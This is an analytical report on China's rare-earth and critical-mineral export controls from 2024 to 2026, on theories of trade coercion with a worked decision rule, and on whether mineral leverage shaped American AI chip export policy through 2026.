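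The notice mentions AI once, in a provision that MOFCOM would decide case by case on applications to export materials used in developing AI "with potential military uses". It would do the same for materials used to develop or produce logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for the equipment and materials used to make them. The leading AI processors are all well below 14 nanometres. The law firm Freshfields notes that these specifications are almost identical to those in American chip controls on China.

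MOFCOM did not ban any of these uses, but it would in principle refuse applications for military purposes. The notice does not explain how to distinguish AI with potential military uses from military use, so officials would have had wide discretion over a chip factory's supplies. The stated aim was national security, and the notice does not address the safety of AI systems themselves.

The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect, because MOFCOM suspended all six notices on 7 November. Only the clause on foreign companies re-exporting Chinese-origin goods applied, for about four weeks.

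### Controls on named companies

In 2026 China began to aim controls at particular foreign companies. In January, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would help defend Taiwan from an attack, China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military or for any use that could strengthen it. On 24 February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list, which bars Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use items without special approval. They included the Japanese space agency and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

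China put another 20 companies on a watchlist, including Subaru and TDK, one of the world's largest magnet makers. Companies on the watchlist can still buy, but the exporter has to submit a risk assessment and cannot use a general licence. The limit of 45 working days does not apply either, so the regulation allows open-ended delays.

*Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, explains that the control list also restricted sales to the 20 listed organisations by companies outside China and Japan. The restrictions therefore reach countries that turn Chinese minerals into parts, as the suspended October rules would have.

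On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM added ten American companies to its export control list, in response to the Pentagon's decision two weeks earlier to add Alibaba and Baidu to its list of alleged Chinese military companies. Most of the ten are defence and drone companies, but they also include MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which is developing a mine and a magnet factory. According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), nobody in any country may transfer Chinese-made dual-use goods to the ten companies, and Chinese exporters had to stop shipments already under way.

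The two rare-earth companies buy little from China. *China Hits Back*, by the metals data company Shanghai Metals Market, argues that they will still lose Chinese processing chemicals and technical help, which could raise their costs and delay their factories. Neither company reported any disruption in the first days.

| Chinese control | What it restricts | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024, first part | All dual-use items for the US military | In force as of Nov 2025 |
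| Dec 2024, second part | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter graphite checks | Suspended until 27 Jan 2027 |
| Feb 2025 | Products of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium, to all countries | In force as of Nov 2025 |
| Apr 2025 | Seven rare earths and related magnets, to all countries | In force |
| Oct 2025 | Five more rare earths, equipment, technology, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 Jan 2027 |
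| Jan and Feb 2026 | Dual-use items for Japan's military and 20 named organisations; 20 more on a watchlist | Outside the US-Chinese truce |
| June 2026 | Dual-use items to ten American companies | In force since 22 June 2026 |

### Effects on trade, prices and factories

The April controls sharply disrupted trade, but most of it then recovered. China's magnet exports fell steeply in April and May 2025 but ended the year higher than in 2024. Exports of all rare-earth products reached a record 62,585 tonnes, up 12.9 per cent, according to Chinese customs data that Sanderson cites.

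The total does not show that exports have shifted from raw materials to finished goods. Exports of dysprosium oxide, which foreign magnet makers need, fell to zero in May. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that China sent the United States only 17 tons of yttrium in the eight months after the controls began, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before. In February 2026 it sent 20 tons, still less than a third of the amount in January 2025. Makers of jet engines use yttrium in coatings that stop parts from melting, and aerospace companies have been rationing it.

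Europe recovered faster than the United States. In November 2025 China's magnet exports to Europe were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, while exports to the United States were 11 per cent lower. CSIS concludes that American imports never returned to their 2024 level, but according to Sanderson, magnet shipments were back at the 2024 average by July. Even by CSIS's account, the shortfall in magnets was small compared with the fall in yttrium.

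Outside China, the prices of the seven controlled rare earths rose far above Chinese domestic prices. Companies in Bavaria paid 9 per cent more for rare earths in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, though that average includes metals China did not control. Dysprosium is one of the seven, and the price of its oxide rose from $91 to $2,377 a kilogram between January 2009 and August 2011, a period that included an earlier dispute in which China halted exports to Japan.

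Besides the carmakers that stopped production in spring 2025, some manufacturers ran their factories below capacity. One company in the EU chamber's second poll expected extra costs that could exceed €250 million, according to Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China's Controls on Critical Goods* (2025). Another put its costs at about 20 per cent of its worldwide revenue for the year. These are the companies' own estimates, and both companies were probably among the worst affected.

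### What limits the tool

MOFCOM can stop a shipment at a Chinese port far more easily than it can track a magnet through a factory in Vietnam. Rhodium Group reports that the ministry has too few qualified staff abroad to check end users, although Beijing is working on the shortage. The October rules would have depended heavily on companies declaring the rare-earth content of their goods to each new buyer.

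A threat can do harm even when it is weakly enforced. *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, argues that the possibility of punishment could discourage companies in other countries from investing in American supply chains. Australian or Malaysian firms, for example, might hesitate to work with MP Materials if they also buy from China. That is plausible, but the brief names no investor who has pulled out.

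Chinese manufacturers have also been paying more for some rare earths since 2025, but the licences are probably not the cause. Sanderson describes price rises in neodymium and praseodymium, which China does not control for export, and attributes them to government limits on production and to demand from makers of electric cars, wind turbines and robots. Restricting exports would normally lower a metal's price at home. The more likely cost to Chinese industry is lost magnet sales. Only about 10 per cent of China's magnet exports go to the United States, according to SMM, so a ban on American buyers alone would cost Chinese magnet makers much less than a global ban.

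The most serious limit on this leverage is that buyers may leave and not return. In the chamber's second poll, 32 per cent of companies planned to buy from other markets, and 36 per cent planned to build capacity outside China with their suppliers, according to Bluewin's *Trade Survey* (2025). CSIS argues that the controls have backfired by pushing governments to pay for new mines and refineries. High prices outside China also help those projects. China could undercut them by raising its production quotas, as it did in 2023 and 2024, but for the controlled metals this would work only if MOFCOM also approved more exports, which would ease the shortage for foreign buyers.

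Japan's experience suggests that ending dependence on Chinese rare earths takes a very long time. After the 2010 halt, its government financed the Australian producer Lynas, and no other country has done more to diversify. China still supplied about 76 per cent of Japan's rare-earth imports in January 2026. According to Rhodium Group, the effort also seems to have pushed some magnet making out of Japan, to countries where companies could use Chinese materials freely. General Motors had a contract for magnets from a new American factory by 2023, but the April 2025 controls reportedly still affected the carmaker.

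### Restraint or escalation

Analysts disagree about whether China is holding back. The RSIS commentary, by Xing Jiaying and Xinyue Hu, describes Beijing's policy as cautious because overusing the controls would speed up the search for other suppliers. It says Beijing tightens them to resist pressure and eases them to bargain. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) reports that Hu saw the same caution in the June 2026 listing, which spared Nvidia and other major chipmakers. Dylan Loh, who researches Chinese foreign policy in Singapore, agreed. He pointed out that China had also barred its government agencies from buying from 46 American companies, although the defence firms among them do not sell to the Chinese government.

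The FDD brief describes the same listing as a deliberate escalation that ended the truce on minerals. The claim that the truce ended has not held up, since China extended both of its suspensions in November 2026. The claim of deliberate escalation has more support, because SMM also sees the listing as a deliberate strike at American efforts to build an independent supply, though it expects little effect on China's own exports.

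The trade figures are consistent with Chinese restraint, because magnets kept flowing to most civilian buyers, but the legal record suggests escalation. In December 2024 China's mineral ban covered sales to one country. By June 2026 MOFCOM was forbidding companies anywhere in the world to supply particular American firms. The October 2025 rules were suspended rather than repealed, so MOFCOM can bring them back without drafting anything new.

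## When a threat of retaliation changes a government's decision

A shortage of magnets affects AI policy only if it changes what a government does, and governments often accept large losses for the sake of security. The theories below are attempts to explain when a government will give way instead.

### Who depends on whom

Albert Hirschman wrote the founding work on the subject, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the war. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces his argument back to Adam Smith, who expected free trade to run through so many small channels that nobody would need to worry about losing one. Hirschman thought free trade could still leave some countries dependent on others. He devised an index to measure how far a country's trade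 relied on a few partners, and it is now used to measure market concentration.

In his theory, a country's power over a trading partner depends on how easily each could replace the other as a supplier and as a customer. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) estimate in *Economic Power in International Trade* that Belarus would lose more than a tenth of its economic activity if its trade with Russia stopped, while Russia would lose less than one per cent. Russia can therefore credibly threaten to stop trading, but Belarus cannot.

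The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye also took time into account in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a disruption if it suffers before its government can change policy, and vulnerable if it still suffers after adjusting. A country whose carmakers hold a two-month supply of magnets is sensitive to a Chinese export ban. It is also vulnerable if they cannot find other magnets or redesign their motors at a reasonable cost.

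Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, moved the focus from pairs of countries to networks. Companies tend to join the network that everyone else already uses, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, served 22 countries in 1977 and more than 200 by 2016. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

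A government that controls the territory also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to gather information and to cut other countries off. With the internet, Farrell and Newman argue, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off. China's mineral licences now provide both powers, since officials learn from applications who uses what and can stop the supply by refusing a licence. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, so their theory fits refined gallium much better than copper.

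The theory does not explain how a government under pressure will respond. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticises it for treating the response as a result of the country's place in the network and for leaving out domestic politics.

### The condition for giving way

Clayton and his co-authors built a formal model of the target's choice. The stronger country demands an economic action x and a political action a. It promises treatment θ₁ if the target complies and threatens treatment θ₀ if the target refuses. The target complies if

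U(x, a, θ₁) ≥ V(θ₀)

U is the value to the target government of meeting the other country's demands and receiving the better treatment. V is the most it can achieve by choosing its own policies. The government gives way if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing and being punished.

Clayton and colleagues define power as V(θ₁) − V(θ₀), the difference between the target's payoff when it is left alone and when it is punished. A concession lowers the target's payoff by V(θ₁) − U(x, a, θ₁). The target gives way when this loss is no greater than the loss from punishment. A threat may therefore be strong enough to secure a small change in a chip control but not its repeal.

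For the threat to work, the target government must also believe that complying will prevent the retaliation. If it expects to lose its mineral supplies either way, it gains nothing by complying.

For a threat to stop selling certain inputs, the model gives the size of the loss as

β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of spending that goes on those inputs, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and β is a number below 1 that reflects returns to scale. If the inputs take 0.03 per cent of spending, the loss is about 0.03 per cent of output times β when σ is 2, and about 3 per cent times β when σ is 1.01. When σ is 1 or below, the formula no longer applies and production stops. This agrees with Akimitsu's argument that losing a cheap input is far more dangerous than paying more for it.

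Clayton and his co-authors simplified this model from an earlier one in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), which appeared in a journal only in 2026. The earlier model, in which the targets are mostly firms, explains why a country might combine several threats. Contracts are hard to enforce across borders, so a supplier's main protection is to stop dealing with a buyer who cheats. If the suppliers of two different inputs both stop dealing with a buyer who has cheated one of them, the buyer has more to lose. Suppliers can then trust it with larger orders, and its profits rise. The country that organised the arrangement can demand part of that gain.

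China's mineral controls look more like an extension of the model, in which the stronger country simply cuts off firms that refuse. The paper lists rare earths with oil and gas as inputs that may give a country power because of physical constraints. But Akimitsu found that countries built their refining capacity, which suggests that this power is less permanent than the comparison with oil implies.

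### A rule for deciding

A government that is considering a restriction can turn this condition into a rough calculation. It should adopt the restriction if

B > C + p × L

B is the benefit of the restriction, C its direct cost, p the chance of retaliation and L the loss that retaliation would cause. For a cut-off of one input,

L = v × s × (1 − a) × (T − K)/12

and L is zero if K exceeds T. The values in this example are invented.

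| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Yearly output that needs the input | $200 billion |
| s | Share of the input bought from the rival | 0.9 |
| a | Fraction of that supply that buyers can replace | 0.3 |
| T | Length of the cut-off | 6 months |
| K | Stocks | 2 months |
| p | Chance of retaliation | 0.25 |

The rival supplies the input for $180 billion of output (200 × 0.9). Buyers can replace 30 per cent of that supply, which leaves $126 billion a year at risk. Stocks cover the first two months, so the country loses four months of this output:

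L = 126 × 4/12 = $42 billion

The expected cost of retaliation is 0.25 × $42 billion = $10.5 billion. If the restriction also costs $5 billion directly, its benefit has to exceed $15.5 billion.

With six months of stock, T − K is zero for a six-month cut-off, so there is no loss and the threat has no force. But a rival that knows the size of the stock can keep the ban in place for a year. The loss would then be 126 × 6/12 = $63 billion, compared with $105 billion without the extra stock. Stocks protect a country fully only if they last at least as long as the rival is willing to continue, but they reduce the damage even when they run out.

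A government should count only the risk of retaliation that its restriction adds. Suppose losing a rival's supplies would cost $42 billion, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of cutting them off anyway, perhaps over tariffs, and a 25 per cent chance if the restriction goes ahead. The restriction adds 15 percentage points, so its expected cost is $6.3 billion, not $10.5 billion. This correction could be large for the United States, since China introduced its April 2025 licences during a dispute over tariffs.

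For an AI safety rule, the benefit is usually the most uncertain number. A limit on a rival's compute that made a trillion-dollar accident 1.55 percentage points less likely would be worth $15.5 billion, the break-even point in the example. Two governments could agree about the threat to mineral supplies and still decide differently because one thinks such an accident is far less likely. For a duty on domestic developers to test their models, p is close to zero, so the decision rule is easier to satisfy.

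The loss formula includes the full value of lost output, although companies can make up some of that production later and stop buying other inputs in the meantime. It also leaves out damage to the companies' suppliers and customers. Buyers find more substitutes over time, so *a* should rise during a long ban.

The formula can also underestimate lost output when it uses average stocks, because some companies hold much more than others. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) reports that Hyundai and Kia held about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets, far more than most companies. Suppose half of an industry has four months of stock and the other half has none, so the average is two. In a three-month cut-off, the half without stock loses three months of output and the other half loses nothing, an average loss of one and a half months. The formula predicts a loss of one month.

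### What the rule leaves out

A government's response to a threat of retaliation depends on who would bear the losses as well as how large they would be. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, argues that a threat works only if it changes the political pressures on the target government. If a country's military is blocking a concession, general economic sanctions may achieve little, while a threat to withdraw military aid could succeed. A mineral ban that hurts carmakers will therefore change a chip control only if the carmakers can influence the officials responsible for it.

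Carmakers are well placed to do so because they are few, large and organised. The people who would benefit from preventing an AI accident are spread across the population and may never know that a rule protected them. If a government counted an organised industry's losses double, the expected cost in the example would rise from $10.5 billion to $21 billion. Frieden notes that governments retaliating against Donald Trump's tariffs have routinely targeted goods and regions that matter to the Republican Party.

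Retaliation also hurts the country that carries it out. For Frieden, a threat's credibility depends on whether the government making it can withstand pressure from those at home who would lose from it. He points out that a good the target badly needs may also be very profitable for the exporter, so a ban would hurt both sides. Gallium is an exception because it makes up so little of buyers' spending that China would lose little revenue by halting exports. China earns more from magnets, so a threat to ban their export worldwide is less credible.

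Camba argues that a rare-earth export ban would also raise prices inside China, and cites an increase of about 40 per cent in the price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025 after a shipment disruption. That increase is weak evidence about export bans, since Sanderson attributes the rise in these metals' prices to other causes.

A government threatened with retaliation can make threats of its own, so p depends partly on its choices. The rival must make a similar calculation before retaliating, and its possible losses include the next chip control. A believable counter-threat therefore lowers the chance of retaliation. If the counter-threat fails, however, the government faces a longer dispute than the rule accounts for, because L covers only one round.

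Reputation can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would leave the threatening country worse off. Clayton and colleagues explain that a country that threatens many others may accept a loss in one case so that the rest believe its later threats. The target has a similar reason to resist, since a government that withdraws one restriction under pressure may face the same threat over the next. Because the rule covers only one decision at a time, it understates what a government loses by giving way.

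Finally, a target that expects threats will prepare for them. It can make more of the input at home or find other suppliers, which reduces s and raises a. Camba argues that China's leverage over rare earths is strongest at first and weakens each time China uses it. He points to Europe, which replaced most of its Russian energy imports within two years of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Japan, however, still relies on Chinese rare earths. The Carnegie Endowment's analysts also expect China's mineral leverage to erode, but gradually.

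### Does mutual dependence prevent coercion?

One objection is that two countries that need each other will not dare to use their leverage. Keohane and Nye argued that globalisation tends to make countries depend on each other and makes coercion less effective, and Nye later suggested that mutual dependence also discourages cyberattacks. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American and Chinese position "mutually assured disruption", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

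Bhattathiripad and Veetil tested whether dependence is mutual. They used a 2022 table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries to simulate cutting trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries in turn. Their model assumes that prices stay fixed, a tenth of the banned trade continues, and companies fail to replace 30 per cent of the rest. In the median pair, one country lost more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. The losses were close to balanced in only about one pair in seven.

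The United States and China are more evenly matched than the typical pair, but China would lose 1.4 per cent of its economic activity and the United States 0.6 per cent. By this measure the United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships. It should therefore have come out ahead in the 2025 confrontation, yet it suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for China's suspension of its October controls.

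The totals probably miss the most important inputs. A table with 50 industries cannot separate dysprosium from other metals, and the model assumes that a buyer can use any seller's output from the same industry equally well. It also assumes that the two countries stop all their trade at once, whereas China has been able to choose the few goods that would hurt most.

A stronger reply to the objection is that some harms come faster than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that country A runs out of a mineral after two months and then loses $10.5 billion a month until it finds substitutes at the end of the first year. Country B loses access to advanced chips, which costs it $2.5 billion a month for five years.

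| Time since the cut-off | A's total loss | B's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $42 billion | $15 billion |
| 12 months | $105 billion | $30 billion |
| 5 years | $105 billion | $150 billion |

B loses more in the end, but A's government faces closed factories within months, and it may have an election before B's losses overtake its own. A would probably be the first to ask for a truce. Real restrictions on magnets and chips differ in a similar way. A magnet shortage stops assembly lines, while chip controls mostly slow the growth of an industry that can stockpile chips and smuggle in more.

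Camba accepts that mineral leverage works faster but concludes that American leverage is worth more, because chips improve with each generation and Chinese companies keep needing new ones. That advantage would matter in a ten-year dispute, but it helps much less in one that a government has to settle within a few months, unless the government has enough stock to wait. It is also easier to delay the harm than to reduce the total, since a country can build up stocks sooner than it can build refineries.

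Dependence did not stop either government from imposing controls between 2022 and 2025, which counts against the strong form of the objection. But it may have limited how long they kept the harshest controls, since both suspended them within weeks of the October 2025 escalation.

Successful threats are harder to find in the record, because when a government gives way early, its rival has no reason to retaliate. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* adopts a test from the political scientist David Baldwin, who argued that analysts should compare the result of economic pressure with what would have happened without it, since targets almost never comply in full. The delay in American restrictions on DeepSeek may be one such success. If fear of escalation caused the delay, as reported, China influenced the decision without withholding anything.

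## How mineral leverage has affected American chip controls

Between April 2025 and November 2026, American officials imposed, delayed, suspended or dropped a series of restrictions on Chinese technology. Nobody can observe what they would have done if American factories had not needed Chinese minerals, so these decisions are the closest available evidence of how mineral leverage affected policy. For each one, the main questions are which rule was planned or in force, what Beijing did, whether US officials gave minerals as their reason, and what else could explain the result.

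Official explanations call for some caution, because a cabinet secretary who has just relaxed a security control has a motive to present the change as part of a bargain, and a government that has quietly given way has a motive to deny doing so.

### The H20 chip, April to July 2025

Nvidia made the H20, a weakened version of its better chips, for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the US government, citing national security, began requiring licences for it, and sales stopped. That month China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, in response to American tariffs rather than the H20 decision. The resulting shortage led Ford to stop making its Explorer at a Chicago plant for a week in May, according to *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (Liu and Lu, 2025), a report for the Chinese magazine Caixin Weekly.

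The United States first responded by adding controls. American officials accused China of breaking promises it had made at talks in Geneva in May, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of chip design software, jet engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials. TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report from June 2025, described these measures as pressure on China to approve rare-earth licences, and judged that officials intended them to be temporary. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a similar account on television, describing the measures as a response to China's use of magnets as leverage.

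The two governments reached an agreement in London on 9 and 10 June. On 27 June China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) confirmed that it would speed up rare-earth exports to the United States, which would lift restrictions in return. By 3 July the three companies that dominate chip design software could sell to China again.

The United States openly traded export controls for minerals, but it conceded little, since it had imposed those controls only weeks earlier. The main controls on Nvidia's chips were not part of the London negotiations, even though Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had urged the government to reverse them. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, was more worried about the precedent. He wrote that the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China and others would keep pushing.

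Five weeks after the London talks, Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales to China. Lutnick, the official responsible for the control, said the planned resumption was part of the negotiations on rare earths and magnets, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal*. His statement was an unusually direct link between minerals and an AI chip.

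The order of events leaves some doubt that the mineral talks led to the H20's release. Liu and Lu report that China's magnet exports to the United States had already risen about sixfold in June, to 353 tonnes, before Nvidia could sell the H20 again. Lutnick may have released the chip to keep the magnets coming, or he may have used the mineral talks to defend a decision that Nvidia had won by lobbying. But Huang had been asking for months, and in June his request was still not part of the negotiations. Most likely both pressures mattered, and the mineral talks gave the government an occasion to grant what Nvidia wanted.

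### The reported freeze on new controls

In late July 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had for some months been told to avoid tough moves on China. The officials said the aim was to avoid disrupting trade talks and to help President Trump secure a meeting with Xi Jinping. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered its questions. Free Malaysia Today reported that twenty security experts and former officials planned to write to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in protest.

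Nobody in the government publicly named minerals as the reason for a freeze. But the trade talks that summer were largely about minerals, so an instruction to protect the talks was partly about protecting the supply of magnets.

The timing of one known rule is consistent with a freeze. In June, according to TTNews, Bloomberg reported that officials had drafted a measure against subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and were debating how to time it without upsetting the negotiations. BIS did not issue the rule until the end of September. If there was a freeze, it delayed this rule by about three and a half months and then ended. Fear of losing magnet supplies would explain such a delay, but so would a wish to keep relations cordial before a summit.

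### The subsidiaries rule and the truce

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, kept companies on the Entity List from buying American technology through subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced its October controls. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and on 30 October he and Xi met in Busan.

The White House described the result as an exchange in which China would pause its sweeping controls on rare-earth magnets and the United States would roll back its expansion of curbs on Chinese companies, according to Lowenkron's *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (2025). BIS suspended the rule on 10 November, 42 days after it took effect. Bloomberg's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the suspension one of the administration's key concessions.

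The concession was wider than the dispute required. BIS suspended the whole rule, including for subsidiaries of listed companies that are not Chinese, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). But it did not repeal the rule, and a second phase of the suspension restores the licence requirements when the pause ends. TTNews' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* described this as a risk of new tension unless the two sides agreed to another pause. They later agreed to one that lasts until 10 January 2027.

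The Busan deal had many other parts. The United States halved a fentanyl-related tariff and dropped the threatened 100 per cent tariff, while China resumed purchases of American soybeans and agreed to let Nexperia's Chinese plants ship chips again. American exporters also had reason to welcome the suspension, because the rule would have forced them to overhaul how they screen customers. But officials knew about that burden when they issued the rule, so it does not explain why they suspended it six weeks later.

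It is less certain that the rule provoked the October controls. MOFCOM published six detailed notices within ten days, so its staff had probably drafted much of the text earlier and were waiting for an occasion. This uncertainty affects who is to blame more than how much leverage China had. China restricted a supply, the United States withdrew a security measure, and the White House described this as an exchange. The withdrawal also fits the condition that Clayton and his co-authors set out, under which a government gives way when conceding does it less harm than the punishment would. The rule was only six weeks old, whereas car factories need magnets to stay open.

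### Approvals of stronger chips

The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, although Nvidia sells more advanced chips elsewhere. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register, a supplier's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. Its production for China may not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

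On 25 February Nvidia's finance chief said the US government had approved small amounts of H200 products for customers based in China, though they had not yet produced any revenue. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, in 21 applications that requested a total of more than 3.4 million, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 of the approved chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. But Nvidia said it had made only limited shipments, and in November it said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

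There is little sign that minerals drove these approvals. A BIS spokesperson defended them by pointing to the extra security requirements in the January rule. The timing also counts against a mineral explanation. If shortages had moved the government, its largest concession should have come when they were worst. Instead, it released the weak H20 in the summer of 2025, soon after car factories had stopped. It approved hundreds of thousands of stronger chips in the spring of 2026, when magnets were reaching most civilian buyers again, though yttrium was still scarce.

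Trump's views explain the approvals better. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official for East Asia, told The Straits Times that whatever others in Washington want, the president believes in exporting technology to China. Trump and Xi also held a summit in May, which gave the government a diplomatic reason to grant the approvals. A wish to preserve the truce, and with it the supply of minerals, may have contributed, but no official has said so, and the approvals would make sense without it.

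### The measures shelved by February 2026

Reuters reported on 12 February 2026 that the Trump administration had put several security measures on hold before the president's trip to Beijing, then planned for April. The measures included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres. Officials had also paused proposed bans on TP-Link routers, the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, and Chinese electric trucks and buses.

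Two of the Reuters sources said the measures were meant to keep Beijing from stealing sensitive data or gaining the ability to sabotage critical infrastructure. These aims don't concern the safety of AI models, but the limits on data-centre equipment still matter for AI because they would have governed the hardware around American computing power. The property firm Jones Lang LaSalle expected American data-centre capacity to grow by almost 120 per cent by 2030. David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that such centres could end up under remote Chinese control.

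China had agreed in October to delay its harshest rare-earth restrictions, but it wanted more in return than the formal terms of the truce. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Reuters that Beijing had made clear that stable relations meant no more export controls or similar technology measures. She thought the threat to rare-earth supplies constrained the president. Cutler was not in the government, and government officials did not mention minerals. The Commerce Department said only that it was using its powers to deal with security risks from foreign technology.

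The sources also described delays that began before the truce. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who runs BIS, had held up the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed agreement from the White House and Lutnick. After the truce, department leaders told the staff who police foreign technology to focus on Iran and Russia. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) noted that Democratic lawmakers accused the White House of trying to avoid confronting Beijing by sidelining officials who worked on the Chinese threat. The TP-Link measure was also delayed because the company had proposed ways to meet the department's concerns, which could lead to a milder rule.

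These decisions, like the Entity List additions that Commerce has approved but not published, are consistent with the idea of constraint but do not establish it. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found the decisions ironic because the United States was letting Beijing gain new leverage through American telecoms and data centres while trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths.

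### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly applied to shipments of chips. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, because no chip entered China. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to close this gap by extending the controls to remote access.

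Pressure on the Commerce Department over a company called Megaspeed rose sharply after the midterm elections. The Singapore-based company rents out the computing power of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and American officials suspected it of diverting chips to China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a White House meeting why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Their sources said that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against the company because he feared escalating the trade war. Bessent later said publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce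 Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Trump came close to confirming this. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He did not mention minerals, but an escalation of the trade war in 2026 would very probably have involved them. The New York Times gave another account of the delay, reporting that Kessler had stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that Commerce had begun an inquiry in 2024, that its agents had checked Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police in 2025, and that the Justice Department had then taken charge of a criminal case.

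BIS announced the new rule on 16 November, a few days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The bureau's press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies do not usually disclaim their own rules, and the wording suggests that the Commerce Department had been overruled.

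### What the rule requires

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster explains that it also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence to switch them to Chinese ones. The rule also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

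"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the score that American export rules use to compare chips. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's data sheet for the standard server version of the H100, a chip from 2022, lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero and so works twice as fast. The export rules count the speed without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second.

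1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit is therefore about 758 H100 chips, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips across several buildings, because data centres that share work as one system count together.

This threshold is low compared with what BIS had already licensed for direct sale. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 by this measure and differs mainly in its memory, so Tencent's 150,000 approved H200s come to roughly 200 times the threshold. The two policies are compatible because China may buy the older chips under conditions, while the new rule aims to keep its companies from renting the newer ones that they may not buy. Bessent defended this combination on 20 November, saying that no further limits on sales of older chips were needed.

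The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except American companies operating there. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the reason given was Lutnick's finding of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries. Most of the burden falls on data centres in South-East Asia.

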